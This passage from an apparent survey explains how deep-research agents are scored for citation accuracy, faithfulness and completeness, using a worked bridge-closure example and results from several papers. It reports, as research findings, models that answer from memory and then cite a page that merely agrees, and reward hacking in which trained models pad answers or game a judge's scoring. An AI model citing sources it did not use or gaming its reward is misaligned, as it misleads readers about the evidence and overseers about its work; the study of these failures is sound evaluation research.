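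FACT's citation accuracy is citation precision with each page judged alone. The Calder Bridge answer would score 4/6, with four effective citations. FACT would discard the claim about the county's longest closure at the first step because it has no citation, and ten more uncited claims would not change the score. FACT therefore does not measure recall, although Hwang and colleagues list DeepResearch Bench among eight benchmarks that use both precision and recall.

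Citation accuracy and the number of effective citations are most useful together. In Du and colleagues' tests, Gemini's deep-research agent had a citation accuracy of 81.4 per cent and 111 effective citations per report. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search had an accuracy of 94.0 per cent and about ten effective citations. A Gemini report therefore contained roughly 25 citations that failed the check, compared with fewer than one in a Claude answer, but it also contained about eleven times as many that passed.

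Du and colleagues compared their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with people on 100 pairs. It matched 96 per cent of the human "support" verdicts and 92 per cent of the "not support" verdicts. At those rates, a system with perfect citations would score about 96, so differences among the top systems may partly reflect judge error. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) reused FACT with the same judge.

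### DeepRubric: citations as a training reward

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model to write research reports. Their citation reward, adapted from an earlier system called DR Tulu, is

$$R_{\text{cite}} = 0.6\,\bar{F}_1 + 0.4\,R_{\text{fmt}},$$

where $\bar{F}_1$ measures whether the sources support the claims and $R_{\text{fmt}}$ measures how the citations are laid out.

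To compute $\bar{F}_1$, the scorer first divides the report using tags that the model writes around each cited passage. The tags identify the source and show exactly which words the citation covers. An LLM judge then gives each cited claim two scores. Recall is 1 if the retrieved snippets fully support the claim, 0.5 if they partly support it and 0 if they do not. Precision is 1 if the snippets are relevant and 0 if they are not.

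The judge decides whether an uncited claim needs a citation. Recall is 0 if it does and 1 if it does not. Precision is 1 either way. The scorer computes F1 for each claim and averages the results.

These marks are more generous than the ones Liu and colleagues used. The judge's instructions define full support as support for most of the information in a statement, so the PwC claim might count as fully supported. Even if the judge called it partly supported, a recall of 0.5 and a precision of 1 would give an F1 of 0.67. Precision is a single mark for all the snippets attached to a claim, so citing page B alongside page A for the cracked girder doesn't necessarily lower the score. Filler that needs no citation raises the score, because each such sentence has an F1 of 1.

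The format score is

$$R_{\text{fmt}} = v\,m\,(0.7 + 0.1\,d + 0.2\,n).$$

The term $v$ is the share of cited identifiers that match something the model retrieved, so invented sources lower it. The term $m$ is the share of cited passages long enough to be meaningful (at least four words and 18 characters). The term $d$ is higher when the citations are spread evenly through the report, and $n$ is the number of different valid sources divided by six, capped at 1.

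The five claims in the Calder Bridge answer have F1 scores of 1, 1, 0, 1 and 0, so $\bar{F}_1$ is 0.6. All four cited pages are real and the passages are long enough, so $R_{\text{fmt}}$ is between 0.83 and 0.93, depending on how the citations are spread out. This makes the citation reward about 0.7. Layout contributes almost half of that. A report with six or more well-spaced citations to retrieved but useless pages could still earn 0.4.

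The citation reward has a weight of 0.2 in Zhu and colleagues' total reward. If the model cited page E, which has the reopening date, instead of page B for claim 3, the citation reward would rise by about 0.13 and the total by less than 0.03. GRPO could still turn that into a large advantage if the rollouts in a group otherwise scored the same, but a modest difference in content, which has a weight of 0.5, would outweigh it.

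### How commercial products score

In the largest of the recent audits, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to commercial search and deep-research products. The set had 168 debate questions, such as why alternative energy cannot replace fossil fuels, and 135 questions from experts in various fields. The results describe the products as of 27 August 2025.

The audit builds two grids for each answer, with a row for every statement and a column for every source that the product lists. Grid $C$ has a 1 wherever a statement cites a source, and grid $F$ has a 1 wherever a source supports a statement. Then

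$$\text{citation accuracy} = \frac{\sum C \odot F}{\sum C}, \qquad \text{citation thoroughness} = \frac{\sum C \odot F}{\sum F},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the grids cell by cell, so the numerator counts the citations that are correct. Accuracy is precision with each page judged alone. Thoroughness is the share of all possible correct citations that the answer includes, which makes it stricter than recall in one respect: an answer that cites one good source for a claim when three are available gets only a third of the credit.

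If the Calder Bridge answer listed all five pages, and they supported nothing beyond what is known, $F$ would contain five 1s and thoroughness would be 4/5. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also report unsupported statements, the fraction of relevant statements that no listed source supports, whether or not the statement cites that source. This would be 1/5 here. Citation recall fails two of the five claims, but page E supports one of them, the reopening date.

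Citation accuracy ranged from 31.4 per cent for GPT-5 with ordinary web search to 79.1 per cent for GPT-5 in deep-research mode. Du and colleagues also tested deep-research agents from three of the same companies, in April and May 2025, and got sharply different results.

| Deep-research agent | Citation accuracy, April–May 2025 (%) | Citation accuracy, August 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 78.0 | 79.1 |
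| Perplexity | 90.2 | 58.0 |
| Gemini | 81.4 | 50.3 |

OpenAI's agent ranks last of the three in the first audit and top in the second. The products may have changed between the audits, which also used different questions and judges. Nobody ran both methods on the same answers, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed to the change in rank.

The August figures also have problems. Gemini's figure is 50.3 per cent in the results table but 40.3 in the text. Perplexity's agent averaged about 30 statements per answer and 0.2 citations per statement, so each answer had around six citations, and three or four of them should have been correct. Yet 97.5 per cent of its relevant statements reportedly had no support from any listed source. Both figures can be right only if nearly all the correct citations were attached to statements that the judge had classed as irrelevant. The judge, GPT-5,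 correlated moderately with human annotators (0.62 on 100 support checks). The audit is weak evidence about which product was best, though it is good evidence that wrong citations were common in 2025.

Citations are also a weak point on DRACO, a newer benchmark of 100 tasks drawn from real use of Perplexity in ten fields. According to the summary in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, the best system scored 65 per cent for citation quality and 68 per cent for factual accuracy, its two lowest scores. DRACO scores reports against weighted lists of criteria, so the 65 per cent is not a share of citations and cannot be compared with the figures in the table.

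## Scoring faithfulness: did the answer come from the sources?

Citation scores compare an answer with the pages it cites, but they do not show how the model arrived at the answer. Suppose the model generated the Calder Bridge's closing date, March 2021, from its training data, then cited pages A and D because both mention it. Citation recall and precision would be the same as if it had taken the date from those pages.

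Researchers use the word "faithfulness" for at least three properties, and each needs its own test.

| Property | Question | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | Does anything the model retrieved support the claim? | A judge compares the claim with all the retrieved text |
| Citation faithfulness | Did the model rely on the source it cites? | Edit the retrieved pages, run the model again and see what changes |
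| Faithful reasoning | Do the model's reasoning, searches and answer fit together? | A judge compares neighbouring parts of the trajectory |

### Groundedness

The groundedness score is the share of claims that are grounded. The Calder Bridge answer has a groundedness score of 4/5 and a citation recall of 3/5. The two scores differ because of claim 3, the reopening date, which page E supports but for which the answer cites page B.

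Comparing the two scores helps to diagnose an error. Claim 3 needs only a different citation. Nothing the model found supports claim 5, about the county's longest closure, so the model should delete that claim or search again. Claim 4, the wrong repair cost, counts as grounded because page C contains the same wrong figure.

The scorer needs the trajectory, because the answer alone doesn't show that the model retrieved page E. When groundedness is the reward, a model can raise its score by retrieving more text, even if it never uses that text, because an extra page can turn an unsupported claim into a supported one but never the reverse.

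### Citation faithfulness

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) sets three conditions for a faithful citation: the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. Ordinary citation checks test only the first two.

They illustrate this with a model that already knows the capital of Germany when asked for it. One retrieved document states that the capital is Berlin, and another praises Berlin's nightlife. If the model answers from memory and then cites the nightlife document because it contains the word "Berlin", a citation check will catch the error. If it instead cites the first document, the check will pass, although that citation is also a post-rationalisation.

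In some systems, the model answers from memory and a retriever attaches citations afterwards, so the citations are post-rationalised by design. When a model writes its citations along with the answer, only an experiment can show whether they are faithful.

Wallat and colleagues suggest two signs of a faithful citation. Changing the relevant fact in the cited document should change the claim or make the model use other evidence. Adding irrelevant material elsewhere should not change the citation, as long as the answer stays the same.

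### The planting test

The planting test checks the second of these signs.

1. The model answers a question from a few retrieved passages and cites them.
2. The tester copies a few words from one of the cited claims and adds them to a passage that the model did not cite for that claim.
3. The model answers the same question again, using the edited passages.
4. The tester checks whether the model now cites the edited passage for the claim.

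The passage that the model cited originally is still available, so a model that cites what it relied on has little reason to switch.

Wallat and colleagues ran the test on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere had trained to give answers with citations. The copied statements were usually two to four tokens long. When these statements were added to an unrelated document, the model cited it in 12 per cent of cases. This rose to 57 per cent for documents the model had classed as relevant but not cited, and 55 per cent for documents it had cited for something else.

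The 57 per cent comes from the one of three artificial conditions that most encouraged unfaithful citation. It also leaves out the 30 to 37 per cent of answers that did not repeat the original statement. Although it is often quoted as the share of unfaithful citations, it does not estimate how often Command R+ post-rationalises in ordinary use.

### The replication, with a control

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in the Batman film *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. When they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead.

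They also asked how often the model would have cited the edited passage without the planted words, and subtracted that rate:

$$\text{effect of planting} = P(\text{cites the passage} \mid \text{words planted}) - P(\text{cites the passage} \mid \text{no words planted}).$$

In the main version of the test, they planted the words in a retrieved passage that the answer had not cited. The control rate must be zero in this version because removing the words restores the original prompt. The model always chose the most likely next token, so it gives its original answer again. For unrelated passages they had to measure the control rate, and it was 0.2 per cent.

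The control matters most for passages that the answer already cited for another claim. When the tester counts only citations attached to the right claim, the model followed the plant 11 to 20 per cent of the time. Counting any citation of the edited passage raises this to 79 to 90 per cent, but the higher figures don't show that the model followed the plant, because it had cited all of these passages before the planting, a control rate of 100 per cent.

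Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model: Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search. Training rewarded correct answers for all three, and for R-Search it also rewarded intermediate steps. The table shows how often each model followed the plant in the main version of the test.

| Question set | Untrained baseline (%) | Search-R1 (%) | ReSearch (%) | R-Search (%) |
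|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

The baseline moved about one citation in seven on two of the sets. On RAGTruth, which uses general web text instead of Wikipedia, it moved only one in 34, so a single overall rate for the model would hide the difference between sets.

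These rates are far below 57 per cent. Khan and Bhuyan counted all answers, including those that did not repeat the claim, but that explains only part of the gap. If every answer that Wallat and colleagues left out had counted as a pass, their figure would still be 36 to 40 per cent. The models, prompts and choice of words also differed, and nobody has separated their effects.

Training on correct answers did not make the citations more faithful. Only one of the twelve comparisons with the baseline was statistically significant, and it showed a worse result, with R-Search following the plant 3.0 points more often on RAGTruth. The experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift of about seven points, so a large improvement is unlikely, but it could have missed a small one. This is unsurprising because the agents' rewards did not depend on which passage they cited.

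The agents did not search in this experiment. Each got the same five passages and had to end every sentence with exactly one citation, a format they had not trained on. Search-R1 declined to answer 52 per cent of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37 per cent for the baseline. The agents might cite differently when they choose their own pages.

What a moved citation proves is also debatable. Once the words are in the cartoon passage, a model told to answer only from the passages could cite it because it is following that instruction. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this possibility but did not check by hand how often it occurs. A moved citation also doesn't show that the original one was unfaithful, because the model may have relied on the Ledger passage the first time. And a model that answers from memory could pass the test every time if it is good at finding the best supporting passage.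 The test shows how easily matching words can attract a citation, which is related to post-rationalisation but does not directly measure how often it happens.

Khan and Bhuyan propose using the test in training. After each rollout, the software would plant some words, run the model again and deduct a penalty if the citation moved. This needs an extra run of the model but no LLM judge. They have not tried it in training. In their experiments, they always added the words at the end of a passage, so a model trained this way might learn to ignore the last line of every passage. Planting the words at random positions would make that harder.

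### Cited but unused

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested whether a model had used the retrieved passages by changing a fact in them. They found a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. The model had used the passages if it gave the false number, and had answered from memory if it gave the original.

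For example, researchers changed the passages about the Seljuk Empire to give 1866 as its starting date. Qwen2.5-7B still answered 1037, the correct date, and cited two of the edited passages. When the researchers changed the date of the first iPhone to 1967, the model repeated 1967, so its citations were faithful even though the answer was absurd.

Across six models, 1.2 to 15.7 per cent of the claims that could be classified came from memory. Within the Qwen family, the rate rose from 1.2 per cent for the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) to 13.3 per cent for the largest (14 billion). Llama-3.1-8B had the highest rate, 15.7 per cent. In the four models larger than 1.5 billion parameters, 89 to 100 per cent of the claims from memory had citations, about the same share as for claims from the passages.

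Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory more often when the dates were changed by more, 4.6 per cent of the time for shifts of two to five years and 16.3 per cent for shifts of 120 to 200 years. Rejecting an impossible date is reasonable, so Abbas and colleagues describe their measure as resistance to contradicting evidence. Rewarding models for following the edited pages could therefore teach them to accept anything they read. In about a quarter of its answers, Qwen2.5-14B did better by repeating the false number, giving the true one as well and objecting that the source looked wrong.

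Small mistakes in such a test can distort the results. At first, Abbas and colleagues edited the passages but not their titles, so a model could still read "2016" in the title "2016 Summer Olympics". When they corrected this and excluded cases where the question itself revealed the number, the rate for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 18.7 to 8.2 per cent.

Abbas and colleagues also tried to identify claims from memory without running the model again, but checking support with entailment models did no better than chance. They attribute this to the check itself, because a model that answers from memory picks a source that agrees with it. That explains ordinary use well but not this experiment, in which the edited passages contradicted every claim from memory. Here the entailment models failed to detect mismatches such as 1866 versus 1037. A stronger LLM judge might have detected them, but it still couldn't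 identify a claim from memory when the page agrees with it.

The best of ten detection methods compared the model's predictions for the disputed number with and without the passages, but at most 45 per cent of the claims it flagged came from memory. The method mainly detects which facts the model has memorised, but a model can memorise a fact and still take its answer from the passages. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the right number without any passages for 220 claims, but it followed the edited passages for 191 of them.

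### How a model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave it simple questions, such as the capital of Uganda, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied parts of the model's internal activity from one run into the other, and measured whether this made the model more likely to write an opening citation bracket or a full stop after the answer.

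In the early layers, the model matched the name in the question with the same name in the document. Many components in the middle layers then contributed to the decision to cite, and no single component controlled it. The model's internal representation of the answer ("Kampala") was not among the most decisive parts. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that the model may decide to cite through a process that runs alongside answering and relies on shallow cues such as matching names.

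This would help explain why four copied words can move a citation. But they studied one model, mostly with one document at a time, and did not trace how the model produces its answer, so they could not establish that the two processes are separate.

They could, however, control the citations. A 20 per cent boost to the components that promote citing restored more than 90 per cent of missing citations, and weakening the components that citing depends on removed nine of 13 unwarranted citations. This changes how often the model cites but does not necessarily make it rely on the source.

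### VERITAS: rewarding faithful reasoning

A search agent also writes out its reasoning, which gives a scorer more to check. *Beyond Correctness* (Xu, Wu et al., 2025) tests three links in the trajectory.

- Think-search: does each search follow from the reasoning before it? An entailment model or an LLM judge decides. A model that writes "I still need the reopening date" and then searches for the bridge's length would fail.
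- Information-think: does the reasoning after a search make proper use of the results? An LLM judge decides. A model that reads page B and writes "this confirms that the bridge reopened in June 2023" would fail, because page B does not mention the reopening.
- Think-answer: does the last piece of reasoning support the answer? The main test for short answers is whether the answer's text appears in that reasoning. This is crude, since "the repair did not cost £12 million" would support the answer "£12 million".

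Search-R1 was trained with an exact-match reward. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several linked facts, the judge approved 82 per cent of its searches but only 56 per cent of its reasoning about the results.

VERITAS, the training method that Xu, Wu and colleagues built on Search-R1, adds two of these measures to the reward:

$$R = R_{\text{EM}} + 0.05\,R_{\text{info-think}} + 0.02\,R_{\text{think-answer}}.$$

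They left out think-search because the models already did well on it. A large judge would have been too slow and expensive for training. Instead, they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet label 27,000 examples and used 24,000 of them to train a 14-billion-parameter model to imitate its labels. On 100 examples that one of the researchers marked by hand, the smaller judge agreed with the human 91 times and Claude 85 times.

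During the first pass through the training data, the model earned rewards only for exact match. The other two terms then rose gradually to full weight. The table gives averages over seven question sets.

| Reward | Exact match | Information-think | Think-answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match only (Search-R1) | 0.431 | 0.608 | 0.808 |
| Exact match and correct format | 0.436 | 0.363 | 0.150 |
| Exact match and information-think | 0.447 | 0.697 | 0.869 |
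| Exact match and think-answer | 0.439 | 0.652 | 0.865 |
| All three VERITAS terms | 0.445 | 0.693 | 0.870 |

The second row shows that accuracy is a poor guide to the model's reasoning. A reward for correct formatting left exact match almost unchanged, but the model often went straight to its next query without discussing the search results. It also tended to keep searching until it reached the limit and had to answer.

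Rewarding information-think alone worked about as well as using all three terms. The 1.6-point gain in accuracy is small but probably not due to chance, since three further training runs scored between 0.442 and 0.446. The gain in faithfulness is harder to interpret because the same small judge supplied the training reward and the final information-think scores, so some of the gain may come from learning what that judge scores highly. The gain was also uneven, from 0.762 to 0.933 on NQ but only from 0.349 to 0.354 on 2Wiki, another set of multi-step questions.

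When Xu, Wu and colleagues applied the information-think reward from the start, its score rose further, to 0.766, but exact match was only 0.433. They call this reward hacking. It could also be an ordinary tradeoff, since accuracy was still no lower than Search-R1's.

VERITAS checks whether the model's written reasoning is consistent with the retrieved pages and the answer. It does not test what caused the answer, and a model could write reasoning to justify an answer it had already settled on, just as it can with a citation. The VERITAS judge also doesn't check whether individual citations are faithful, because Search-R1 gives short answers without citations.

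### Does it matter where the claim came from?

Many readers only want to know whether a claim is true. If page A is reliable and gives the closing date, it confirms the date whether the model took it from the page or from its training data. Most citation scores are based on the "According to this source" standard, which also requires only that the source support the claim.

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a source that corroborates a claim from one that contributed to it. The paper mainly treats training data as the contributing source, but the distinction also applies to retrieved pages. Corroboration is enough for a reader who opens the cited page and can judge it.

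Whether a model relied on its sources matters more when readers can't check everything. Wallat and colleagues argue that documents in law and medicine may be too complex to simply compare with the claim, so readers also need to know that the model used them properly. A model that starts with an answer from memory may cite the one page that agrees and leave out four that don't. The citation would pass a check, but the answer would mislead readers about the evidence as a whole.

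Whether an answer came from its sources also matters when someone has to establish responsibility for harm or correct the system. If the £12 million figure came from page C, removing that page from the search index could fix the answer. If the model remembered the figure and cited page C afterwards, it could repeat the mistake even after the page was removed. Worledge and colleagues make the same point about fact-checking in general, which can show that an answer is wrong without explaining why the model produced it.

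## Scoring completeness: does the answer cover what it should?

A scorer can check accuracy, citations and groundedness by going through the claims in an answer. Completeness also depends on what the answer leaves out, so the scorer needs a list of what a good answer to that question would contain. The Calder Bridge answer doesn't mention that a weight limit is still in force, and a judge who read only the question and the answer would have no reason to look for one.

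An expert or a language model can write the list, or an expert can edit a model's draft. The writer's sources matter as much as the choice of writer. Someone who has read the council's pages will know about the weight limit, but someone working from the question alone may not. Zhu and colleagues collect the evidence first, then write the question and its criteria together, so they don't have to guess what the question requires.

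### Nuggets

A nugget is one fact that a good answer to a question should contain. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), introduced nugget scoring in 2003. An assessor read the relevant documents, listed the facts, marked the essential ones as vital, and checked each system's answer against the list.

For TREC's 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation, NIST assessors needed about two and a half hours per question to write a list, or about an hour to edit a model's draft. *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoNuggetizer, which automates the whole process.

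1. A language-model tool called UMBRELA picks out the passages that are at least related to the question.
2. GPT-4o works through these passages and keeps updating a list of up to 30 nuggets, each between one and 12 words long.
3. GPT-4o labels each nugget "vital" or "okay" (useful but optional), and the program keeps the 20 most important.
4. GPT-4o reads an answer and marks each nugget as supported, partly supported or not supported. It matches by meaning, so the answer need not use the same words.

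The main score is recall over the vital nuggets:

$$V_{\text{strict}} = \frac{\text{vital nuggets that the answer fully supports}}{\text{all vital nuggets}}.$$

A second score, $A_{\text{strict}}$, does the same for all nuggets. Partial support counts for nothing in either.

| Nugget | Importance | Does the Calder Bridge answer contain it? |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge closed in March 2021 | Vital | Yes |
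| A girder had cracked | Vital | Yes |
| The bridge reopened in June 2023 | Vital | Yes |
| A weight limit is still in force | Vital | No |
| The repair cost £8 million | Optional | No, it gives £12 million |

The answer scores 3/4 on the vital nuggets and 3/5 on all of them. As with item-by-item marking, the wrong cost lowers the score no more than a missing one would, and the unsupported claim about the county's longest closure doesn't lower it at all. The score also depends on which nuggets are labelled vital. If the list had marked the cost as vital, $V_{\text{strict}}$ would be 3/5. On the same TREC questions, people labelled 59 to 61 per cent of their nuggets as vital, and GPT-4o labelled 66 to 70 per cent of its own nuggets as vital.

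### How well automatic and human nugget scores agree

Pradeep and colleagues compared automatic and human scores for 45 sets of answers to 56 questions. NIST assessors edited a draft list for 36 of the questions and wrote their own lists for the other 20. They matched all the answers to these lists by hand.

The comparison uses Kendall's τ, which is the share of system pairs that the two methods rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Without ties, the methods agree on $(1+\tau)/2$ of the pairs. For the vital score, τ was 0.887 with the edited lists and 0.727 with the handwritten ones, so the methods agreed on roughly 94 and 86 per cent of pairs. Some of the gap comes from testing the handwritten lists on fewer questions, since τ with the edited lists fell to 0.826 on a subset of 20 questions.

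Those figures come from each system's average over many questions. When Pradeep and colleagues ranked the answers to one question at a time, τ averaged between 0.360 and 0.539, depending on the lists and the score. This means the two rankings agreed on about 68 to 77 per cent of pairs of answers, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

The lower figures are the relevant ones for training, because GRPO compares each rollout only with other rollouts for the same question. Rollouts from one model may also be harder to rank than answers from different systems, because they are likely to be more alike.

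Most of the possible improvement seems to come from better lists. When people edited the lists and GPT-4o did only the matching, τ within a question rose from 0.490 to 0.662 for the vital score. This split would suit training, because someone writes each list once but the judge has to match it against every rollout.

GPT-4o marked more strictly than the assessors. On the edited lists, it marked 27.2 per cent of nuggets as fully supported, while the assessors marked 35.6 per cent. Pradeep and colleagues did not measure how much two assessors would disagree, so some of this gap may be ordinary variation between markers.

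### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for scoring the answers to one question. A criterion can be a nugget, such as "gives the reopening date", but it can also require a comparison or a warning, or describe a fault. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used these rubrics to train models, basing the criteria on a stronger model's reference answers.

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, score an answer $y$ to a question $x$ as

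$$S(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, J(r_k, y)}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k},$$

where $r_k$ is a criterion, $w_k$ is its weight, and $J$ is the judge's mark of 0, 0.5 or 1. A criterion with a negative weight describes a fault, so meeting it lowers the score. The denominator includes only positive weights. An answer that meets every positive criterion and has no listed fault scores 1, and a bad enough answer scores below zero. ASearcher-Web-7B, an open search agent, averaged −13.0 out of 100 on HealthBench, whose rubrics penalise harmful advice.

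Suppose the rubric for the Calder Bridge question gives each of the four vital facts a weight of 2 and the cost a weight of 1, and gives the fault "gives a wrong repair cost" a weight of −2. The answer scores (6 − 2)/9 = 0.44. Without the sentence about the cost it would score 6/9 = 0.67, so the scoring now favors leaving out a figure the model has not confirmed.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a different formula, which awards points for avoiding a fault and divides by the sum of the weights' absolute values. Under it, the same two answers score 6/11 = 0.55 and 8/11 = 0.73. An empty answer scores 2/11 = 0.18, compared with 0 under the first formula.

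If the rubric is the only reward and the judge's marks are the same, both formulas give identical advantages in GRPO. For any one question, the second score is a fixed multiple of the first plus a constant, and GRPO's normalisation removes both the multiple and the constant. The choice of formula matters when the rubric score is added to other rewards, because it changes how much a given difference in content counts relative to them.

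### DR Tulu: criteria that change during training

DR Tulu-8B is an open model that searches and writes long, cited reports. To build it, Shao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 16,000 example trajectories, mostly from GPT-5. They then trained it with GRPO on about 9,000 questions, as follows.

1. Before training, software searches for each question and passes the results to a language model, which writes the first criteria. These stay in use throughout. (About 4,000 of the questions came with ready-made criteria instead.)
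2. At each training step, the model being trained produces eight rollouts for a question. GPT-4.1 reads them, including the text they retrieved, along with the current criteria. It then writes new criteria for strengths, newly found facts and faults that the current ones miss.
3. GPT-4.1-mini marks all eight answers against the criteria.
4. The program discards any added criterion on which all eight answers got the same mark. It ranks the rest by the standard deviation of their marks and keeps at most five per question.

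The last step removes criteria on which all the answers tie, since ties give GRPO no signal. If all eight answers give the bridge's closing date, a criterion for that date cannot separate them, but if only two mention the weight limit, a criterion for the limit can. However, the program may also keep a criterion that the judge marks erratically, because erratic marks also have a high standard deviation.

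Criteria based on search results are more specific than those a model writes without searching. An answer can meet the criterion "the response should discuss benchmarks" by inventing a benchmark, but to meet "the response should mention benchmarks A and B" it must name the right ones. Only 22 per cent of the criteria written without searching stated a specific fact like this, compared with 56 per cent of those based on an initial search and 52 per cent of those added during training.

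The added criteria can also catch faults nobody predicted. In a small test, Shao and colleagues trained a model on a single request, for a survey of retrieval-augmented generation. The only initial criterion was that the answer mention the first paper on the subject. Some rollouts contained irrelevant Python code. The procedure added criteria that penalized it, and the code became less common than in a run with fixed criteria.

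### What DR Tulu gained

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B with search | After fine-tuning | After GRPO | Gain from GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA-CS2 | 57.2 | 72.3 | 88.3 | 16.0 |
| HealthBench | 5.9 | 38.1 | 52.8 | 14.7 |
| ResearchQA | 46.3 | 68.5 | 75.7 | 7.2 |
| DeepResearch Bench | 18.2 | 39.0 | 45.4 | 6.4 |

The final average is 65.6, slightly above the 64.9 of OpenAI's much more expensive deep-research agent. Training took a lot of compute, about 27,000 GPU-hours over 70 days.

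The largest gain, 16 points on ScholarQA-CS2, comes mostly from better citations rather than more complete answers. The score is the average of four measures. Coverage of the rubric rose from 81.4 to 92.4, answer precision (relevance) from 91.0 to 98.8, citation precision from 65.3 to 90.5, and citation recall from 51.6 to 71.6. The two citation measures therefore account for about 11 of the 16 points, and coverage for fewer than three.

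DR Tulu's training also included a separate citation reward. Shao and colleagues argue that the gains came from the rubrics, because the average score was 61.2 when they switched this reward off between steps 650 and 1,300 and 60.6 when they left it on. But both runs had used the citation reward for the first 650 steps, when the model could have learned to cite well. In the main run, they switched it back on for the last 650 of 4,000 steps because citation quality had dropped. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement in citations came from the rubrics.

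A second experiment compared sources of criteria. It used only scientific questions, started from an earlier fine-tuned model and ran for 500 steps without adding any criteria.

| Source of the criteria | ScholarQA-CS2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 73.4 | 37.5 | 68.6 | 39.4 | 54.7 |
| One general rubric for all questions | 80.6 | 36.0 | 65.0 | 37.5 | 54.8 |
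| A model that did not search | 83.2 | 34.8 | 66.6 | 37.6 | 55.6 |
| Search results | 82.8 | 37.9 | 66.9 | 39.3 | 56.7 |

Almost all the improvement was on ScholarQA-CS2, the benchmark closest to the training questions. On that benchmark, the criteria written without searching did slightly better than those based on search results. The search-based criteria did better on average because the model's scores fell less on the other benchmarks.

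Adding new criteria during training raised the average score on three benchmarks by up to two points compared with using only the initial search-based criteria. This gap widened as training went on, but it is a fairly small part of the total gain.

### Lists that miss content or go out of date

A correct and useful fact doesn't raise the score if it isn't on the list. If the Calder Bridge answer had explained which route lorries must take instead, it would still have scored 3/4. During training, DR Tulu's procedure can add a fact that the first search missed, but only if one of the rollouts finds it.

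Facts also change. If the council lifts the weight limit, a correct answer will lose points if the list still requires the limit. Making a new list from a new search can fix this, but the new list may differ for other reasons. When Shao and colleagues repeated 100 searches a week later, the two sets of top-ten results shared an average of only six pages. Even searches repeated almost immediately shared fewer than eight.

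A fixed list of criteria can also stop working because the model learns how to satisfy it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes removing a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that a stock template is a less reliable way to score well. The same remaining criteria apply to all rollouts for a question, since otherwise an answer could earn a higher reward just by getting easier criteria.

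### Why longer answers score higher

Adding text to an answer cannot lower its recall unless the additions contradict something already there, so recall does not penalize padding. TREC limited padding by capping answers at 400 words. But a longer answer may also be better, because it has room for more of what the reader needs. On ScholarQA-CS2, the open agent WebExplorer-8B wrote answers about two-thirds as long as DR Tulu's and scored 78.6 for coverage, compared with 92.4 for DR Tulu. The benefit seems to stop beyond a certain length. OpenAI's agent wrote more than three times as much as DR Tulu and scored 91.5.

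Training on a reward that favours longer answers can seriously reduce their quality. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions with rubric rewards, then asked three frontier models to compare its answers with those of the untrained model. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent when they did not. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

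The answers had become much longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. The rubrics did little to discourage this, since about 90 per cent of their weight was on things an answer should contain and less than 9 per cent was on things it should avoid or get right. Nobody can list every way an answer might be wrong or padded, though it is easy to list the facts it should include.

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, add a penalty for unnecessary or false content. Their reward, FORK, divides the answer into units of about one sentence. Each rubric criterion has one credit, split equally among the sentences that address it, so repeating a point adds no credit. An LLM judge sets the minimum credit a sentence needs to count as necessary and separately decides whether each sentence is correct. Precision is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct,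 and the reward is a weighted harmonic mean of precision and rubric recall.

With five equally weighted criteria, the Calder Bridge answer has a recall of 3/5. If the minimum is one credit, two of its four sentences are necessary and correct, so its precision is 2/4. The reward is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which counts them equally and gives 0.55. Deleting the sentences about the cost and the longest closure raises the reward to 0.75.

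Training with FORK gave similar coverage to training on recall alone, with answers 2.6 times shorter. The FORK model beat the untrained model in 68.0 per cent of comparisons on medical questions, while the model trained on recall alone beat it in 10.6 per cent. Another language model, GPT-5.4, judged these comparisons, so they are weaker evidence than a test with doctors or patients.

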